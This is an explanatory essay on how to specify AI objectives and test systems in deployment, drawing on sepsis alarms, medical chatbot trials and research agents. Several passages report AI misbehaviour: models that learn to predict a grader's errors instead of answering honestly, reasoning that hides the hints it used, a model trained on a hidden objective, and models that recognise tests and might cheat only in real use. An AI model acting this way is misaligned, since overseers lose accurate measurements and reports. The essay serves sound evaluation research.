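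A little variety in the training examples isn't always enough to teach the intended goal. Agents trained in a maze with a reward of cheese in the top right corner learned to head for the corner, and they kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large region. The developer also has to know which feature to vary, and may not have decided what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake if the developer cared about shape, but not if they cared about colour, and the reward did not distinguish between the two.

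### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer usually checks a reward only in the situations she has in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore proposed that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants instead of as a complete statement of it. In the paper's main example, an engineer expects her robot to cross dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava.

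1. The engineer writes a reward that works on her training maps. It favours dirt over grass and gives lava no value, because she never thought of it.
2. The robot considers many possible true rewards. For each one, it works out how good the behaviour that the written reward produces on the training maps would be. The better that behaviour, the more likely she would have been to write this reward:

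   P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

Here β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards.
3. Bayes' theorem turns this into a probability for each possible true reward. Rewards that favour grass become unlikely. Rewards that differ only in the value of lava keep their relative probabilities, because the training maps contained no lava.
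4. On a new map, the robot chooses the route that does best in the worst plausible case.

Suppose that each square of dirt is worth −1 point and that a square of lava could equally well be worth −10, 0 or 10. The direct route crosses four squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven squares of dirt.

| Value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −7 |
| 0 | −4 | −7 |
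| 10 | 6 | −7 |

A robot that followed the written reward would drive through the lava. A robot that averaged over the three cases would too, because the direct route averages −4, which is better than the detour's average. Uncertainty about the reward protects the robot only if the robot also plans for the worst case, which is −14 for the direct route and −7 for the detour.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps had only dirt and grass around the target, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. Their robot entered lava much less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each square. Both robots did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that sorted every square into a familiar terrain. The robot that took the reward literally did worse because the classifier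 could mistake lava for the target. The other robot had a harder calculation because the classifier's output was not a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, so it had to find weights that matched the behaviour in training and also work out how uncertain those weights were.

The method has several limits. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid a pot of gold, as the last row of the table shows. The method must plan a route for many possible rewards, which is slow in complex settings. The list of possible rewards must include one close to the truth, and the follow-up *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise needs a prior probability for each. The method also assumes that the written reward works well in training, so if the engineer got the value of grass wrong, the robot will confidently repeat her mistake. It can reveal that the value of lava is unknown, but a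 person must still supply that value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer further questions would be essential.

### Principles and rubrics

Language models let developers state an objective in ordinary prose. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic described in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers against written principles, and its choices replace human judgements of harmfulness in training the reward model. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in its Model Spec. A rubric is more specific and lists criteria for a single task. For a medical question, it might give 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and subtract 4 for inventing a dose. A second model, the grader, marks which criteria an answer meets and adds up the points.

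Grading against a written rubric has advantages over using a reward model trained on comparisons alone. Developers can read the criteria, see why an answer got its score, and correct a mistake by changing a sentence. The grader also has general knowledge, so it may mark down a dangerous suggestion even if no criterion mentions it. Rubrics also work for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice.

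The grader is still a learned model and may misjudge unfamiliar answers. Someone also has to choose the points, which again means weighing one aim against another. Writing a principle down also does not ensure that training follows it. OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy, copied on Longterm Wiki, links to a section on avoiding sycophancy in the Model Spec of 11 April 2025, so OpenAI had written the principle down two weeks before it released the flattering update.

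There is little good evidence on how well rubrics carry over to tasks that are hard to check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with rubrics improved answers to medical questions more than training with a single overall grade. But the medical test, HealthBench, also uses a model to score answers against a rubric, so the gain might partly come from answers that suit such graders.

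Friedl and colleagues show how training a model to say whether code is correct could go wrong. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that is optimal for the training objective will give the answers the evaluator expects instead of honest ones. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce such a model.

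Suppose a grader judges every program in training correctly, but 10 of the next 100 programs contain a bug too subtle for it to detect. An honest model reports the 10 bugs, while a model that has learned to predict the grader's verdict approves all 10 programs. Both models had perfect scores in training, but on the new programs the grader would mark the honest model wrong ten times.

The theorem covers training that depends only on a model's behaviour and has no preference among equally capable models. It doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings, though Friedl and colleagues don't offer such a solution. Developers can also have experts establish the right answers for some of the hard programs and include those in training. These would help in the same way as the randomly placed coins in CoinRun, because the honest model and the one that predicts the grader would no longer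 get the same score. Nobody knows how many such cases a language model would need, and for some questions no expert can supply the answer.

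## Testing a system where it will be used

A developer who can't make the records representative or write down the whole objective can still test the system where people will use it, or somewhere close. Hospitals have long run such tests, so most of the evidence here is medical. The main kinds of test differ in which cases they use and whether anyone acts on the system's output.

| Test | Cases | Does anyone act on the output? | Does it test the sample? | Does it test the objective? |
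|---|---|---|---|---|
| External validation | another site's past records | no | yes, for that site and period | only if the testers choose a better outcome than the training label |
| Silent running | current cases as they arrive | no | yes, for the site's present cases | as above, and it can't show the effects of acting |
| Randomised trial | people assigned by chance to have the system or not | yes, in one group | yes, for the kind of people enrolled | yes, for the outcomes it measures |
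| Staged release | a small share of users at first | yes | yes, for the early users | for whatever the developer measures |
| Monitoring | everyone, after release | yes | yes, as conditions change | for whatever the developer measures, usually without a comparison group |

### Another hospital's records

Epic released the first version of its sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals installed it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

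Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, catching 33 per cent. An alarm that went off equally often at random would have caught 18 per cent. Doctors had already given antibiotics promptly in most of the cases the real alarm caught, leaving 183 in which it might have made a difference. Staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one such case.

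University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the lower AUC, both related to how Epic labeled sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores from after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, who led the work, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

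The study changed both the patients and the label, so the published figures don't show how much of the drop came from each. The team could have separated the two effects by also scoring the predictions for the Michigan patients against Epic's label. The difference between Epic's figure and that score would be a distribution gap, and the rest of the drop would come from the definition of sepsis.

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7 per cent of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance, though with samples this large even modest differences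 produce a figure near 100 per cent. Validation at one hospital is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will perform at another.

### Silent running and the second sepsis alarm

In silent running, the system scores current patients but staff don't see the scores. This tests it on the data available when it makes a prediction, which can be less complete than the finished record. Hiding the scores also keeps the system from influencing the outcomes that testers use to judge it.

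Suppose an alarm picks 100 of 1,000 patients at random. All 1,000 have failing organs, and a patient counts as having sepsis if a doctor also orders cultures and antibiotics. Doctors do this for 10 per cent of patients without an alarm, but for 30 per cent of those with one, because the alarm worries them. The records then show sepsis in 30 of the 100 patients with an alarm and 90 of the 900 without. The alarm seems to identify patients at triple the risk, although it picked them at random. If it had run silently, both rates would have been about 10 per cent.

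In 2022 Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. They defined sepsis by failing organs together with cultures and antibiotics. For each health system, they found the score at which the alarm would catch 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the study.

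| Health system | AUC | Score needed | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded from the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

The excluded patients developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, and Epic advises against using the model's scores in that situation. At Michigan, an alarm that catches 60 per cent of the remaining cases catches only about 42 per cent of all cases. The cut-offs also don't transfer between hospitals. If Michigan adopted Emory's cut-off of 37, it would miss many of the cases it catches at 14.

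The first version ran silently during the study and did worse in all four systems, with AUCs from 0.65 to 0.84. This comparison may favour the second version, because its alerts were live and could prompt the cultures and antibiotics that define sepsis. The hospitals couldn't run both versions silently, because they relied on the alerts for patient care. A large bias is less likely, because the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the switch and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old version.

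The new version also kept most of its accuracy when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The study didn't test whether the alarm helped patients. Epic told the researchers that by August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

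### When people have to use the output

Accurate predictions help only if the system fits into people's work. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020), Emma Beede and colleagues at Google studied a system for detecting damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina, which was used in eleven clinics in Thailand. Nurses had previously sent such photographs to specialists and could wait weeks for an answer, while the system took only minutes.

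The system had matched specialists on stored photographs, but in the clinics it rejected 21 per cent of the first 1,838 images because their quality was too low to grade. Many nurses took the pictures in rooms that they couldn't darken properly. The system's instructions were to refer patients with ungradable pictures to a specialist, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. Slow internet connections also delayed the screening.

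The poor pictures were a gap in the data that silent running in the clinics could have revealed. The objective also left out the clinics' aim of avoiding needless travel. Refusing blurred pictures protects the system's accuracy, but it also led to needless journeys, which appeared only when nurses acted on the output.

The study in Thailand had no control group. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that had one, though it used written scenarios instead of real illness. Three doctors wrote ten cases and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then assigned 1,298 British adults to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever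 they normally would, usually a search engine.

When the models received the whole case, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time and chose the right response 56.3 per cent of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and were worse at naming a condition; the control group's odds of naming a relevant one were 1.76 times theirs.

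The conversations suggest where the right answers were lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7 per cent of cases when it had the full description, but in only 65.7 per cent of its conversations with participants. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never added any. Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were right. Participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate, with 39 per cent of the conditions right.

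Tests without human participants would not have predicted this. Models sometimes scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions, even where their users scored below 20 per cent. When the researchers replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and they did well on different cases from the human participants.

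The three models date from 2024, and participants who weren't ill may have tried less hard than worried patients would. Better models might ask about symptoms that users leave out, which would remove one cause of the failures. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes testing this because benchmark cases are already organised, unlike a patient's first complaint. It tests whether models ask the key questions first and correct a patient's unsafe plans.

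Tests of newer models show that an exam can also make a model look weaker than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly repeated another study that had found models underestimating emergencies. Its five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 63.6 per cent with an exam-style format and 70.1 per cent with messages written as a patient might write them. No patients took part, so the results show how models respond to realistic messages, not what people do with the answers.

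### Research that experts had to judge

Research has no outcome like a diagnosis to score it against, so Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, relied on the judgment of the people who knew the problem best. They took the central question from each of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, and gave it to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

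The agents did all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. Both papers were still clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One question was how to detect distribution shift in the inputs of a model for tabular data. After several attempts failed, the agent working on it concluded in its paper that no detector of that kind could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

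In most tests of AI research ability, a system tries to improve a fixed number, such as training speed, and agents have sometimes beaten experts at this. These questions had no such number, but there were automated reviews. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the experts. But it listed fatal faults beside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. Because both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the stricter reviewer can tell good papers from bad ones or simply rejects everything.

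The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The core research team is also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway fashion. A repeat of one task with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same faults. But two papers can't establish how often agents fail at research, and stronger models have come out since. The study is better evidence that a high score for engineering skill doesn't guarantee good research judgement, or vice versa.

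### Explanations as a check

Testers must decide in advance what to measure. Lipton proposed that interpretations serve the aims "that we deem important but struggle to model formally". Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argued that people need explanations when the problem is incompletely stated. Sorting letters by postal code doesn't require explanations, because mistakes matter little, and neither does an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly. A loan system may require them, because nobody can list every way it might discriminate.

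The best argument for this view is that an explanation of what a prediction depends on can help an expert find a fault that nobody thought to test for. Doctors found the asthma rule in the pneumonia model this way.

For this to work, the explanation must describe the model correctly, and the person must notice what is wrong. Even simple models can mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination can appear to raise flu risk in one model and lower it in another that also includes old age and weak immunity. Explanations that a system produces after its decision may also not describe how it reached that decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints to the answers in questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints it used only about 25 per cent of the time.

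Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend judging explanations by whether they help people do the real task better, for example by finding more errors. Many studies use easier measures instead, such as asking which explanation people prefer or counting the rules in a model. These measures are also proxies, because an explanation can be short and well liked without helping people find errors.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues had 457 American clinicians diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0 per cent without AI, and predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could have been due to chance. Some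 of the highlighted areas had nothing to do with the disease, but many clinicians followed the model anyway.

Specialists with time and better tools may do more. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Searching the training data also helped, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of interpretability.

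Records of what a system did are useful in a similar way, even though they don't explain its internal workings. Bean and colleagues read conversations and found the missing symptoms, and Kirgis and colleagues read logs and found where their agents gave up on promising ideas. But members of the Kirgis team disagreed about whether the same logs showed that the agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had become stuck on an early belief. Explanations can therefore help people find faults that a score misses, but an explanation that shows no faults is poor evidence that the system has none.

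### Rare harms, late labels and systems that recognise a test

Some important effects are too small or too rare to detect in an ordinary trial. About 10 per cent of the sepsis patients in the four health systems died in hospital. If an alarm lowered this to 9 per cent, a trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Only 3.3 per cent of the hospital visits involved sepsis, so the trial would have to cover more than 800,000 visits, over three times as many as the study did. If a harm that normally affects one person in 10,000 became twice as common, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting the increase.

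Staged release limits how many people a harmful system reaches, but the first stage can miss a rare harm. If a company with a million users starts with 1 per cent of them, and one user in 10,000 suffers serious harm, the first stage has a 37 per cent chance of including no cases. The early users may also differ from later ones, and the developer may measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI did in its trial of the flattering GPT-4o update.

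Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use, so it can eventually reveal rarer problems. How soon it does so depends on when the labels arrive. A hospital can usually tell within days whether a patient had sepsis, but a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays. Until then, the bank can monitor only the inputs and predictions. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* that when COVID-19 reached American hospitals, the share of patients who set off Epic's first sepsis alarm on an average day rose from 9 to 21 per cent. A hospital could notice this rise at once, without labels, but couldn't tell from alert counts alone whether more patients were in danger or another disease was setting off false alarms.

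Labels can also mislead when the system works. Suppose 25 of every 100 patients with an alarm would fall seriously ill without early treatment, and treatment prevents ten of these illnesses. The records then show only 15 ill patients, so the share of correct alarms appears to fall from 25 to 15 per cent. A randomised comparison group would reveal the benefit, but there usually isn't one after a full release.

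Some language models can distinguish a test from real use, a problem that doesn't arise with a sepsis alarm. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because the researchers consider it increasingly infeasible to hide a test from capable models.

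If a model recognises that it is being tested, testers have less reason to assume that it will behave the same way in real use, although recognition alone doesn't prove that its behaviour differs. Suppose a model cheats in 5 per cent of the tasks it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90 per cent of tests, testers will measure a cheating rate of 0.5 per cent, while users will experience a rate of about 5 per cent.

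Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by running the model on requests from real users without showing them its output. This works when the output is an answer that testers can withhold. An agent that sends emails or changes files has to see the results of its actions before it can continue, so testers must either let it act on the world or build a simulated copy, which it may recognise as a simulation.
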